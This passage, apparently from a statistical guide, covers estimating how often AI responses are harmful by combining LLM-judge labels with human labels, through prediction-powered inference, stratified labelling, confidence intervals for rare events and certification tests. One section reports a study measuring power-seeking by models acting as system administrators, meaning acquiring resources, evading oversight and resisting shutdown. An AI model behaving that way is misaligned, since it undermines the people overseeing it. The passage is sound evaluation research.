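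| True harm rate | 90% sensitivity, 98% specificity | 100% sensitivity, 98% specificity | 90% sensitivity, 99.8% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.4 |
| 1% | 1.4 | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| 5% | 2.6 | 3.4 | 7.0 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 25.5 | 5.4 |

At a true rate of 1%, catching every harmful response barely helps. Raising specificity to 99.8% helps a lot, because it cuts the expected false alarms in 10,000 responses from 198 to 20, while the judge correctly flags 90. At a rate of 50%, misses matter more. An evaluator improving a judge's prompt for a rare harm should therefore work on false alarms first, unless the judge misses a large share of the harm.

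A judge's agreement with human labels is a poor guide to how much labelling it saves. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge can have high agreement and no bias, yet save nothing. Suppose 1% of responses are harmful and a judge flags a random 1% without reading them. It agrees with the human labels 98.0% of the time, slightly more often than the judge in the 1% case (97.9%). Its flag rate is right on average, but its flags are uncorrelated with the human labels (ρ = 0), so its savings factor is 1.

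### Eight judges on the same responses

Wan and colleagues published enough counts to calculate a savings factor for each of their judges. The table pools both Llama models and assumes unlimited judge labels. For comparison with the error counts, 48 of the 1,040 responses were harmful.

| Judge | Errors | ρ² | Savings factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, yes/no, criteria | 17 | 0.66 | 2.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 23 | 0.63 | 2.7 |
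| GPT-4o, yes/no, no criteria | 22 | 0.58 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o, 0–10 scale, criteria | 31 | 0.52 | 2.1 |
| Refusal-phrase matching | 34 | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 | 0.44 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o, 1–5 scale, no criteria | 32 | 0.42 | 1.7 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 80 | 0.04 | 1.04 |

Llama Guard 3 had the highest J, but the yes/no GPT-4o judge with criteria would save slightly more human labelling because it raised 8 false alarms, compared with Llama Guard's 20. The 37 refusal phrases, which cost almost nothing to run, would halve the labelling. OpenAI Moderation would save about 4%.

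These factors apply only to this data set. If Llama Guard 3 kept its sensitivity and specificity on responses with a true harm rate of 1%, its factor would fall from 2.7 to 1.4. The factor also varies between the two models in the study. For the HarmBench classifier, it is 2.2 on Llama-2 and 1.6 on Llama-3, where the classifier missed 16 of 26 harmful responses. The counts are also small, so just four more false alarms would have lowered Llama Guard 3's factor to 2.5.

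### When the savings stop at a factor of two

Dorner and colleagues were mainly interested in new models that are better than the judges available to assess them. A model's score is the share of its responses that people would mark as correct or safe, and a judge's agreement is how often it matches those marks. Their main theorem is that if the judge's agreement is at least 50% but no higher than the model's score, ρ² is at most ½, so the judge can at most double the effective number of human labels.

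For harm labels, the score is 1 − θ, so the condition is that the judge makes at least as many errors as there are harmful responses. If a judge with positive J makes T correct flags, F false alarms and M misses, there are T + M harmful responses and F + M errors, so the condition holds exactly when F is at least T. At most half of the flags are then correct, so λ* is at most ½. Since J is at most 1, the product of λ* and J, which is ρ², is also at most ½, which gives the limit.

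Plain PPI gains nothing from a judge this weak, because it needs a λ* above ½.

The argument for the assumption doesn't carry over well to harm labels. Dorner and colleagues list safety benchmarks among the settings they cover, but their argument supposes that judging a task is about as hard as doing it, so that a model that beats the judge at answering questions will often score higher than the judge's agreement rate. A judge may recognise bomb-making instructions easily even if the model under test is far more capable, and a model's harm rate is a poor guide to how hard its responses are to classify.

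The limit applies when the judge makes more errors than there are harmful responses. The judge in the 1% case makes 208 errors per 10,000 responses, and 100 of those responses are harmful, so the limit applies. With 99.8% specificity it would make about 30 errors, and the limit would not apply. In Wan and colleagues' data, only OpenAI Moderation made more errors than there were harmful responses, and four of the other seven judges have factors above 2.

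Dorner and colleagues also bound the savings factor for better judges. If a judge makes at least ε times as many errors as there are harmful responses, for some ε between 0 and 1, the savings factor is at most 2/ε. Llama Guard 3 made 23 errors on a sample with 48 harmful responses, so ε is 0.48 and the bound is 4.2. Its actual savings factor was 2.7.

The limit of two becomes harder to avoid as models get safer, because harmful responses become rarer while most of the judge's false alarms remain. The limit applies to a judge with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity once the true harm rate drops below 2.2%. Anthropic's grader flagged 0.47% of Claude Fable 5.1's responses on claude.ai. If that were the true harm rate, a judge would have to make fewer than about one error in 210 responses to avoid the limit.

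### Savings that researchers have measured

The first estimates of the savings for language systems were low. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, collected 10,000 human judgements of machine-written summaries and answers to questions. Instead of a judge, they used automatic scores of the time, such as BLEU and ROUGE, which mostly count the words a text shares with a reference text. Their estimator, which is essentially tuned PPI, reduced the number of human judgements needed by 7–13%, a savings factor of 1.08 to 1.15.

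Part of the problem was the automatic scores, and part was disagreement among the people. Chaganty and colleagues separate the two in their formula for the savings factor:

$$\frac{1+\gamma}{1-\rho_f^2+\gamma}$$

Here ρ_f is the correlation between the automatic score and the average human judgement of each item. γ measures disagreement as the variance among people's judgements of the same item, divided by the variance of the average judgement across items. For most of their rating questions, γ was between 0.6 and 1.2. At γ = 1, even a perfect automatic score would only double the value of the human labels. When they removed the disagreement by averaging several people's judgements, the existing scores multiplied the value of the labels by 1.42 to 1.69.

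Disagreement limits the savings for harm labels in the same way. Suppose labellers always call 0.5% of responses harmful, and call another 1% harmful half the time. The harm rate is 1%. A judge that gave the exact chance of a harmful label for every response would still have a savings factor of only 4.0, because nothing in a borderline response predicts which label it will get. A clearer criterion for harm can therefore save labels even if the judge stays the same. It may also change θ, since the evaluator would be measuring something slightly different.

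Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024) report better results in *AutoEval Done Right*. They estimated the accuracy of five image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using each classifier's own confidence as the prediction. PPI++ increased the effective sample size by about 50%, a savings factor of 1.5. The gain was similar for models that predict how well mutated proteins function.

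Their test with language-model judges is closer to harm labelling, but its gain was smaller. They took 16,000 human preferences between pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena and had GPT-4o-mini judge the same pairs. This raised the effective sample size by 20–25%, and the range across all the judges they tried was 20–35%. With a gain of 20–35%, an evaluator needs about 17–26% fewer human labels for the same precision.

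In a third set of tests, Dorner and colleagues calculated the ceiling from real data. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, they used one model's answers as the answer key for another. The savings factor stayed below 2 except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 compared pairs of chatbot responses in place of experts, the factor came close to 2 for some models but never reached it. Using a judge's confidence instead of its bare answer raised the factor, but on MMLU it still stayed below 2 when the model under test was stronger than the judge.

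Most of the judges in Wan and colleagues' data do better than this. One likely reason is that most of those responses were refusals or clear compliance, and telling these apart is easier than picking the better of two good answers. None of these tests used responses with a harm rate near 1%, where a judge needs extremely high specificity to do as well.

Arawjo's rule of thumb, based on simulations that used statistical tests to compare models, is that worthwhile gains begin at a ρ² of about 0.4. At that level, each human label is roughly as informative as 1.5 labels would be without the judge. Seven of the eight judges in the table exceed this threshold, but the judge in the 1% case falls short at 0.27.

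### How many labels to collect

An evaluator can use the same mathematics before any labelling begins. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, treats the evaluation as a two-stage sample, with judge labels for all N responses first and human labels for a random m of them second. Kim starts from n*, the number of human labels that the evaluator would need without a judge, and sets the variance of the two-stage estimate equal to the variance from n* human labels. Solving for m gives

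$$m=\frac{n^{*}(1-\rho^2)}{1-\rho^2\,n^{*}/N}$$

In Kim's example, n* is 200 and ρ² is 0.70. If the judge labels 2,000 responses, people need to label 65. An evaluator with 100 human labels needs only 400 judge labels. Adding judge labels always lowers m, the number of human labels needed, but never below n*(1 − ρ²), which is 60 here.

For a harm rate, suppose the evaluator expects a rate of about 1% and wants a 95% interval of ±0.5 percentage points. Without a judge, the number of human labels is

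$$n^{*}=\frac{1.96^2\times 0.01\times 0.99}{0.005^2}\approx 1{,}522$$

The table gives the human labels needed with a judge of 90% sensitivity.

| Responses labelled by the judge | Specificity 98% (ρ² = 0.27) | Specificity 99.8% (ρ² = 0.74) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,396 | 914 |
| 10,000 | 1,153 | 454 |
| Unlimited | 1,105 | 403 |

With the weaker judge and 10,000 judge labels, the evaluator saves about 370 of 1,522 human labels. Adding more judge labels would save fewer than 50 more. With the better judge, going from 2,000 judge labels to 10,000 halves the number of human labels needed. These figures are for a human-labelled sample drawn at random. Using the judge's verdicts to choose which responses humans label can reduce the number needed further.

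The formula needs a value for ρ² before the main sample exists, so the value usually has to come from a pilot. Kim warns that a small or unrepresentative pilot may overstate ρ², and then the evaluator collects too few labels. This is a serious risk when harm is rare. In the earlier sample of 500, 5 of the judge's 14 flags were correct and ρ² was 0.29. If 7 had been correct, ρ² would have been 0.43, and the formula would have given a sample size of 930 human labels instead of 1,153. Even so, if the true ρ² were 0.27, using 930 labels would widen the interval only from ±0.50 to ±0.55 points, and the estimate would still be unbiased. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low value of ρ² or checking a range of values.

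### Planning a comparison of two models

To find out which of two models is safer, an evaluator needs enough labels to detect a difference of a given size. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives formulas that take the harm rate and the judge's sensitivity and specificity as inputs. Suppose one model has a true harm rate of 1% and the other 2%, and the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. With separate random samples and no judge, each model needs 2,316 human labels. With unlimited labels from a judge of 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, each needs 1,458. The saving is 37%, more than this judge would give at a 1% rate alone, because the judge is more useful on the model with the higher harm rate.

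Evaluators usually send both models the same prompts, so they can compare the two responses to each prompt. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) studies this design for machine translation. When automatic scores are plentiful, the share of human labels saved is the squared correlation between the difference in the two outputs' human scores and the difference in their automatic scores.

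A judge's savings in a paired comparison can therefore be quite different from its savings on either model alone. If the judge wrongly flags both models' refusals of the same bomb-making request, the two errors cancel in the difference. If it flags only one model's refusals, as OpenAI Moderation mostly did with Llama-3 in Wan and colleagues' data, the errors remain. An evaluator planning a paired comparison should estimate the correlation from a pilot in which humans label both models' responses to the same prompts.

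## Which responses should people label when harm is rare?

A random sample of 500 responses in the 1% case contains about 14 that the judge flagged and 486 that it passed. Nearly all of the 486 are harmless, so most of the labels confirm what the evaluator already expected. The flagged responses are much less predictable, since about 31% of them are harmful. An evaluator can therefore get a more precise estimate from the same 500 labels by having people label a larger share of the flagged responses.

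### Labelling the two groups at different rates

The judge flagged 288 of the 10,000 responses and left 9,712 unflagged. Suppose people label a random 150 of the flagged responses and a random 350 of the others. The labelling probability π is then 52% (150/288) for a flagged response and 3.6% (350/9,712) for an unflagged one.

The raw share of harmful responses among the 500 would be far too high. People would find about 47 harmful responses, nearly all of them flagged, and 47/500 is 9.4%. The evaluator has to weight each labelled response by 1/π:

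$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{R_i\,Y_i}{\pi_i}=W_1\bar Y_1+W_0\bar Y_0$$

R is 1 if a person labelled the response. W₁ and W₀ are the flagged and unflagged shares of the full set (2.88% and 97.12%), and Ȳ₁ and Ȳ₀ are the shares of labelled responses in each group that people judged harmful. Each labelled response represents 1.9 responses if it was flagged and 27.7 if it was not.

The estimate is unbiased because each harmful response is labelled with probability π and counts 1/π times if labelled, so it contributes exactly one on average. This holds even if the judge is inaccurate, because the evaluator knows π.

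### Dividing the labels

With m₁ labels in the flagged group and m₀ in the unflagged group, the variance is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)=\frac{W_1^2\sigma_1^2}{m_1}+\frac{W_0^2\sigma_0^2}{m_0}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the human labels within a group, √(μ(1 − μ)) for a harmful share of μ. One more label in a group reduces the variance by about W²σ²/m². If that figure were larger in one group, the evaluator could gain by moving a label there, so at the best division the two figures are equal. This means that m is proportional to Wσ, the group's size times its standard deviation. Survey samplers call the rule Neyman allocation, after the same Jerzy Neyman.

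| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all responses (W) | 0.0288 | 0.9712 |
| Harmful share (μ) | 31.25% | 0.103% |
| Standard deviation (σ) | 0.464 | 0.032 |
| W × σ | 0.0133 | 0.0311 |
| Labels out of 500 | 150 | 350 |

The flagged group is 3% of the responses and gets 30% of the labels. The standard error is the sum of the two Wσ values divided by √500, or 0.20 percentage points. Labelling 500 responses at random gives a standard error of 0.45 points without the judge and 0.38 with the tuned correction. Reaching 0.20 points without the judge would take about 2,500 random labels.

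### When people find no missed harm

That standard error is correct as an average over repeated samples, but it is misleading for any one sample. Only 10 of the 9,712 unflagged responses are harmful, so a random sample of 350 of them contains 0.36 harmful responses on average, and about 70% of the time it contains none.

In a typical sample, people find 47 harmful responses among the 150 flagged ones and none among the 350 others. The estimate is 0.0288 × 47/150, or 0.90%. The textbook formula gives the unflagged group a standard error of zero, so the interval, 0.69% to 1.12%, reflects only the uncertainty about the flagged group. If people had found one harmful response among the 350, the estimate would have been 0.28 percentage points higher.

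If people label n responses from the unflagged group and find no harm, the 95% upper limit on the group's true harmful share, r, is about 3/n. This is the rule of three. It holds because the chance of finding no harm in n labels is (1 − r)^n, or about e^(−nr), which falls to 5% when nr is about 3. For 350 labels, the limit is 0.86%. The unflagged group makes up 97% of all responses, so missed harm could raise an estimate of 0.90% by as much as 0.83 percentage points.

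In the 1% case, the textbook interval still does moderately well, with coverage of about 88%, because the judge flags most of the harmful responses. It does worse with a judge that misses more. If sensitivity is 60%, 40 of the 100 harmful responses go unflagged, and there is a 24% chance that 350 labels include none of them. The evaluator would then report a harm rate of about 0.6%, with an interval from roughly 0.43% to 0.77%, when the true rate is 1%.

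A pilot that finds no misses can also distort the allocation. If the evaluator puts the resulting σ₀ of zero into the formula, every label will go to the flagged group and no miss will ever be found. It is safer to plan with a harmful share that the pilot hasn't ruled out. At a share of 0.86%, the formula would assign about 65 labels to the flagged group and 435 to the unflagged group.

### Intervals that survive a zero

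For 0 out of 350, the Wilson interval is 0 to 1.09%, and the Clopper–Pearson interval, often called exact, is 0 to 1.05%. The Clopper–Pearson interval includes every rate that gives at least a 2.5% chance of a count at or below the observed one and at least a 2.5% chance of a count at or above it. Both upper limits are higher than the rule of three's because a two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, while the rule of three allows 5% on one side.

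The evaluator then has to combine the two groups' intervals. One approximate method multiplies the distance from each group's estimate to its upper Wilson limit by the group's share of all responses, then takes the square root of the sum of the squared results. The weighted distances are 0.22 percentage points for the flagged group and 1.05 for the unflagged group, which combine to 1.08. With the lower limit calculated the same way, the interval for the typical sample is 0.70% to 1.98%.

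A random sample of 500 responses, five of them harmful, gives a Wilson interval of 0.43% to 2.32%. Labelling flagged responses at a higher rate makes a realistic interval about a third narrower than this, although it cuts the standard error by more than half, from 0.45 to 0.20 percentage points.

Arawjo tested intervals for yes/no data on samples of up to 100, with true rates from 2% to 98%:

| Interval | Average coverage | Worst coverage | Average width |
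|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 82.6% | 16.6% | 0.18 |
| Percentile bootstrap | 82.5% | 16.6% | 0.18 |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 0.21 |
| Jeffreys (Bayesian) | 95.6% | 89.0% | 0.20 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% | 0.23 |

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the labels. If no labelled response is harmful, no resample includes a harmful response either, and the interval again has no width. That probably explains most of the worst results in the table, since at a harm rate of 2% a sample of 15 has no harmful response 74% of the time. Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval and strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for samples under 100. For a claim that a model is safe, the Clopper–Pearson interval seems worth using despite its extra width, because its coverage doesn't drop below 95%.

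### What evalstats recommends, and for which rates

Arawjo's recommendations come with evalstats, a Python package that chooses an interval or test to suit the data and can correct for judge error with PPI. The correction calls for randomly chosen human labels. The package does not report corrected results with fewer than 15 labels per condition, and the recommended minimum is 30.

Correction can matter even when a judge agrees well with human raters. In one demonstration, six language models scored 860 student essays on four topics, and their average score agreed substantially with human scores (weighted kappa of 0.66). The judges' scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but the human scores for all the essays did not (p = 0.47). The corrected test, which used 30 human-scored essays per topic, also showed no significant difference (p = 0.31). For yes/no labels, higher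 agreement reduces the risk of a false positive, but in one simulation with heavy judge bias, the false positive rate was still about 37% at a kappa of 0.81.

Thirty labels are enough for essay scores, which vary from one essay to the next, but at a harm rate of 1%, a random sample of 30 responses has a 74% chance of containing no harmful ones. The main PPI simulations for yes/no data used rates around 50%, and the two real yes/no data sets had rates of 51% and 28%. So the evidence that evalstats' corrections work doesn't extend to rare harm, although its interval tests go down to 2%. The package also can't yet handle stratified designs, such as labelling 150 flagged and 350 unflagged responses.

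Its treatment of small samples is still useful. PPI++ estimates its weight λ from the human labels, and with 15 to 50 of them the estimate is so noisy that PPI++ can do worse than the human labels alone. Evalstats therefore moves the estimated weight towards a second figure, τ:

$$\lambda=w\hat\lambda+(1-w)\tau,\qquad w=\frac{m}{m+20}$$

The package computes τ by resampling the labelled responses 800 times and recording how often the estimated weight is at least one half. It also widens the interval to allow for uncertainty in λ.

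PPI also has a zero-count problem. If the judge and the human labellers agree on every response in the sample, the judge's measured error and its variance are both zero. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary responses, one false alarm and one miss, and disclosing them. With 30 labels, this addition alone makes a plain PPI interval about ±8.7 points wide, which is fair because 30 agreements provide little information about a 1% rate. With 500 labels, it adds about ±0.55 points.

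### Certifying that a rate is below a limit

Sometimes the evaluator only needs to know whether the harm rate is below some limit L. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a hypothesis test. The starting assumption is that the rate is L or higher, and the evaluator certifies the model only if the data would be unlikely under that assumption. This is meant to keep the chance of certifying a model that is over the limit to at most 5%.

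If the true rate were exactly L, the judge would be expected to flag a share p_L of responses:

$$p_L=(1-\text{Sp})+J\,L$$

Se and Sp are the judge's sensitivity and specificity, estimated from a random human-labelled sample with m₁ harmful and m₀ harmless responses. The test certifies the model if the judge's flag rate is below

$$c=p_L-1.645\sqrt{\frac{p_L(1-p_L)}{N}+\frac{L^2\,\text{Se}(1-\text{Se})}{m_1}+\frac{(1-L)^2\,\text{Sp}(1-\text{Sp})}{m_0}}$$

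As in the Rogan–Gladen variance, the terms under the root cover the flag rate, sensitivity and specificity.

Suppose the limit is 2% in the 1% case, a random sample of 500 labelled responses includes 5 harmful ones, and the estimated error rates are exactly right. Then p_L is 3.76% and c is 2.61%. The judge flagged 2.88%, which is above c, so the model fails certification even though its true rate is half the limit. If the evaluator had known the judge's error rates for certain, only the first term would remain, c would be 3.45%, and the model would pass.

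Feng and colleagues call this difference the "Oracle Gap". In their illustration, with a limit of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels, every practical method fell short of the test with known error rates. They acknowledge that their test has less power than versions based on PPI, but justify it as a way to diagnose the judge. Their experiments on Jigsaw comments, a hate-speech data set and SafeRLHF (model responses with safety labels) agreed with their theory about when a judge improves on human labels alone.

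In the 1% case, a test using only the 500 random human labels would certify the model if at most 0.97% were harmful, so the expected 1.0% just misses. The judge-based test misses by a wider margin because, like the Rogan–Gladen estimator, it relies on estimates of the judge's error rates. The model does pass with the stratified sample. With 47 harmful responses among the 150 flagged and none among the 350 unflagged, the approximate method above gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of about 1.7%.

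Feng and colleagues say their error control holds in finite samples, but the cutoff uses a normal approximation and estimated variances, and both are doubtful when harm is rare. If a sample contains five harmful responses, a judge with 90% sensitivity has a 59% chance of catching all five. Its estimated sensitivity is then 100%, and the sensitivity term in the variance formula is zero.

### Putting bounds on the judge's error rates

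With so few harmful responses, the estimated sensitivity can take implausible values. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, restrict it. Their method finds the harm rate, sensitivity and specificity that together make the observed labels most likely, while keeping the two error rates within set bounds. The quantity it maximises is

$$\begin{aligned}\ell={}&n_{11}\log(\theta\,\text{Se})+n_{10}\log(\theta(1-\text{Se}))\\&+n_{01}\log((1-\theta)(1-\text{Sp}))+n_{00}\log((1-\theta)\text{Sp})\\&+\tilde n_1\log p+\tilde n_0\log(1-p)\end{aligned}$$

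where n₁₀, for example, counts responses that people called harmful and the judge passed. The last line covers responses with only a judge label, of which the judge flagged ñ₁ and passed ñ₀, and p is the expected flag rate.

The bounds come from the human-labelled sample. For each error rate, Shen and colleagues first treat all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then update on the labels and keep the central 75% of the resulting distribution. In the earlier example, where the judge caught 5 of 6 harmful responses and raised 9 false alarms among 494 harmless ones, sensitivity must lie between about 57% and 91%, and specificity between roughly 97% and 99%.

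The bounds don't change the estimates in that example. Without them, the most likely values are a sensitivity of 84%, a specificity of 98.1% and a harm rate of 1.23%, which matches the efficient estimator. The bounds matter only when the judge's labels on the remaining responses would move its estimated error rates outside them, which happens mostly when there are few human labels.

A 75% range misses the true value about a quarter of the time, and if the two ranges err independently, at least one of them misses it about 44% of the time. Shen and colleagues accept some bias in exchange for lower variance. Their method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other unstratified methods, which lowers the typical error by less than 5%. A version that groups responses by the judge's confidence reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30%, which lowers the typical error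 by up to about 16%.

Bounds taken from elsewhere, such as a developer's claims about a judge, carry a greater risk because more data won't correct them. If an evaluator assumes the judge's specificity is at least 99% when it is really 98%, the estimator has to count most of the false alarms as real harm. With enough judge labels, the estimate in the 1% case would be at least 1.9%, nearly double the true rate.

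### A case: power-seeking in 2,800 runs

In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) applied a correction to a behaviour about as rare as the harm in the 1% case. They had seven models act as system administrators on an isolated Linux machine and looked for power-seeking, meaning acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting shutdown beyond what the task required. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, flagged 51 of 2,800 task runs (1.82%).

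Two annotators reviewed all 51 flagged runs, confirming 40 and rejecting 11. They also reviewed 51 random unflagged runs and found no power-seeking. They found none in a further check of unflagged runs either, though the paper doesn't report how many they checked. From this, Azarm and colleagues assumed that all 2,749 unflagged runs were harmless, which gives a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 2,749/2,760, or 99.6%. The Rogan–Gladen formula then gives an overall rate of 1.43%, which equals 40/2,800. The paper's corrected rates by model range from 0% for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

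The formula is very sensitive to specificity at rates this low. With sensitivity held at 100%, the overall figure would change as follows:

| Specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 99.8% | 1.62% |
| 99.6% | 1.43% |
| 99.4% | 1.23% |
| 99.0% | 0.83% |
| 98.5% | 0.33% |

Each 0.2-point drop in specificity, equivalent to five or six more false alarms, lowers the corrected harm rate by about 0.2 points. In the published figures, for example, the judge flagged about 0.75% of GPT-5 mini's runs, which a specificity of 99.6% would correct to 0.35%. The paper reports 0.28%, which fits a slightly lower specificity of about 99.53%, as do its rates for the other models.

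People had read every flagged run, so the study could have reported each model's confirmed cases directly, without estimating specificity or assuming that it was the same for all seven models.

Without weights, the first 102 reviewed runs give a specificity of 82%, because the judge flagged 11 of the 62 harmless runs among them, and the corrected rate is about −19%. Weighting each unflagged run by 2,749/51 restores the specificity to 99.6% without assuming anything about the runs that nobody read.

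Missed cases are the larger source of uncertainty. If the judge had missed another 40 cases, the true rate would be double the corrected one, but a random sample of 51 unflagged runs would still include none of them about 47% of the time. By the rule of three, people would have to read about 206 unflagged runs and find no missed cases to rule out that many misses. The additional checks may have covered that many runs, but the paper doesn't report how many they covered. Its standard-error formula, which gives about ±0.55 points for the pooled runs, leaves out this uncertainty because it assigns zero variance to an estimated sensitivity of 100%.

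Azarm and colleagues state that the 2,749 labels are an assumption. They also ran a positive control in which they prompted a model to seek power, and the judge flagged all 40 runs. This is good evidence that the judge recognises blatant cases, but weaker evidence that it recognises subtle ones, especially since the researchers had revised the judge's prompt to make it flag less.

### Choosing responses as the labels come in

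An evaluator can adjust the labelling rates as labels come in. If early labels show that the judge often misses harm in one kind of response, people can label more of that kind. The allocation rule also extends to single responses. The best probability of labelling a response is proportional to √(μ(X)(1 − μ(X))), where X is everything known about the response and μ(X) is the probability, given X, that a person would label it harmful. This square root is the standard deviation of the human label given X. Early labels can improve the estimate of μ, and so improve the choice of which responses to label next.

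The estimate stays unbiased if the evaluator sets and records each response's probability of being labelled before seeing its label, then weights the label by one over that probability. At every step, the weighted label then equals the true label on average, given everything seen so far. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to a website that ranks models by asking people to compare pairs of answers. The site uses earlier results to choose each pair, and the method weights each comparison by one over its selection probability. In simulations, the method reduced evaluation costs by up to 53% with no loss of precision.

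Sargent and colleagues also prove that some random sampling has to continue unless the judge is perfect. For harm rates, responses that the judge rates as plainly safe shouldn't have a tiny labelling probability. If π is 0.1% for them, a single harmful response found among them counts as 1,000 and adds 10 percentage points to the estimated rate for a set of 10,000.

### Rates near one in 100,000

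Better label selection stops helping when harm is extremely rare. Suppose 10 responses in a million are harmful. A judge with 98% specificity would wrongly flag about 20,000 responses, and people would have to read more than 2,000 flagged responses for each harmful one. A judge with 99.99% specificity would wrongly flag only about 100, so people could read every flagged response, but they still couldn't rule out harmful responses that the judge missed. If they also read 10,000 unflagged responses and found no harm, the harmful share of that group could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which is 30 times the true overall rate. Lowering that limit to 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 labels.

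When a model has been trained to avoid a particular failure, its remaining failure rate can be estimated indirectly. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) make the failure common, measure its rate and extrapolate back to the safety-trained model. They compare each next word's probability before and after safety training, then generate text with that change reversed and exaggerated. A number α sets the strength, with −1 giving the safety-trained model, 0 the original, and higher values more frequent failures. In their main example, a small model sometimes wrote an insecure comparison of two secret codes. Two thousand attempts usually produced no failures, but 1,024 attempts at α = 4.5 produced 124.

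The estimate extends a straight line on a logarithmic scale from the chosen strength α* to the target strength β:

$$\log\hat P(\beta)=\log\hat P(\alpha^{*})+(\beta-\alpha^{*})\,\hat s$$

P̂ is the failure rate, and the slope ŝ comes from how quickly the probability of each observed failure changes with α, so the method needs no labels at other strengths. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct sampling. The method used at most about 1,000 labelled responses per estimate for rates down to about 1 in 100,000.

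A factor of three is coarse, but it is much more informative than a count of zero. The method requires access to the model both before and after safety training, and the straight line may not hold at the lowest rates. Reichherzer and colleagues used a fixed automatic rule to identify failures, which works for a line of code. For harmful text, people could label the amplified batch instead, since 1,000 labels is manageable.

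## Does it matter if the judge's errors depend on whether the response is harmful?

If the judge's errors depend on whether the response is harmful, the corrected overall harm rate will still be right on average, provided that people label a random sample. This holds even when the judge misses most of one kind of harm. The dependence matters when the evaluator breaks the rate down by topic, and it matters even more when the human labellers make the same mistakes as the judge.

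### Three assumptions that sound alike

Someone who worries about dependent errors may have any of these assumptions in mind:

- Independence from the truth: the judge's error, Ŷ − Y, has nothing to do with the human label.
- Uniform error rates: the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on every kind of response, whatever its topic, language or length.
- Random labelling: whether a person labels a response has nothing to do with whether the judge got it wrong.

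With yes/no labels, independence from the truth fails for every imperfect judge. A judge can only err downwards on a harmful response and upwards on a harmless one, so the error and the label always move in opposite directions:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat Y-Y,\;Y)=-\theta(1-\theta)(1-J)$$

This is zero only when J = 1. If corrections relied on independence from the truth, they would never work.

These estimators rely on choosing the responses for human labelling at random, which makes the judge's average error on the labelled sample equal, in expectation, to its average error on the full set. Chen and colleagues prove that PPI is unbiased for a judge with a single sensitivity and a single specificity, but their proof uses only averages, so it still holds if both vary from one kind of response to another.

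### A judge that catches one kind of harm and misses another

Suppose a judge catches 95% of harmful weapons advice but only 20% of harmful misinformation, and labels 10,000 responses:

| Responses | Number | Flagged | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful weapons advice | 200 | 190 | 10 misses |
| Harmful misinformation | 300 | 60 | 240 misses |
| Harmless | 9,500 | 190 | 190 false alarms |
| All | 10,000 | 440 | 440 |

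The true rate is 5.0% and the plug-in estimate is 4.4%. If people label a random sample of 1,000 responses, they will find 25 misses and 19 false alarms on average. The judge therefore undercounts harmful responses by 6 in 1,000, and adding 0.6 percentage points to the plug-in estimate gives 5.0%. To make this correction, the evaluator doesn't need to know that the judge is poor at misinformation, or even that the set contains two kinds of harm.

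The other corrections also give 5.0% here. Rogan–Gladen uses the pooled sensitivity of 50%, which is wrong for each kind of harm separately but right for this mixture. An evaluator who borrowed the 95% sensitivity from a separate test on weapons requests would get 2.6%. Borrowed error rates are valid only if the judge's error rates are the same for every kind of harm, or at least if both tests have the same mixture of harms.

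Human labels narrow down the overall harm rate mainly because the responses to label are chosen at random. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) gives bounds on what can be concluded from a set of labels when nothing is known about how people chose the responses. If 1,000 of 10,000 responses are labelled and 50 of those are harmful, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.5% (no other response is harmful) to 90.5% (every unlabelled response is harmful).

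The uneven errors reduce precision. The squared correlation between this judge's labels and the human labels is 0.26, so each human label combined with the judge gives as much precision as about 1.4 human labels alone. If the judge caught 95% of both kinds of harm, that figure would be about 3.0.

### The same problem in earnings data

Economists have long dealt with survey answers whose errors depend on the truth. For instance, people with high earnings might understate their earnings more than people with low earnings do. Chen, Hong and Tamer (2005), in *Measurement Error Models with Auxiliary Data*, allow any correlation between the true values and the errors, but they require a second data set that shows how the true values are distributed for each reported value. Their main assumption is that this distribution is the same in both data sets.

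For a yes/no judge, the assumption is that the share of flagged responses that are harmful is the same among the responses people labelled as among the rest, and likewise for passed responses. In the example, these shares are 57% for flagged responses and 2.6% for passed ones. Random labelling ensures that the assumption holds.

The mix of reported values can differ between the two data sets, so labelling a larger share of the flagged responses, chosen at random, doesn't break the assumption. Chen, Hong and Tamer illustrate their method with a regression of the returns to schooling, using 1978 survey answers matched to Social Security records. The mismeasured variable is the outcome, as it is when a judge labels harm.

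### Rates by topic

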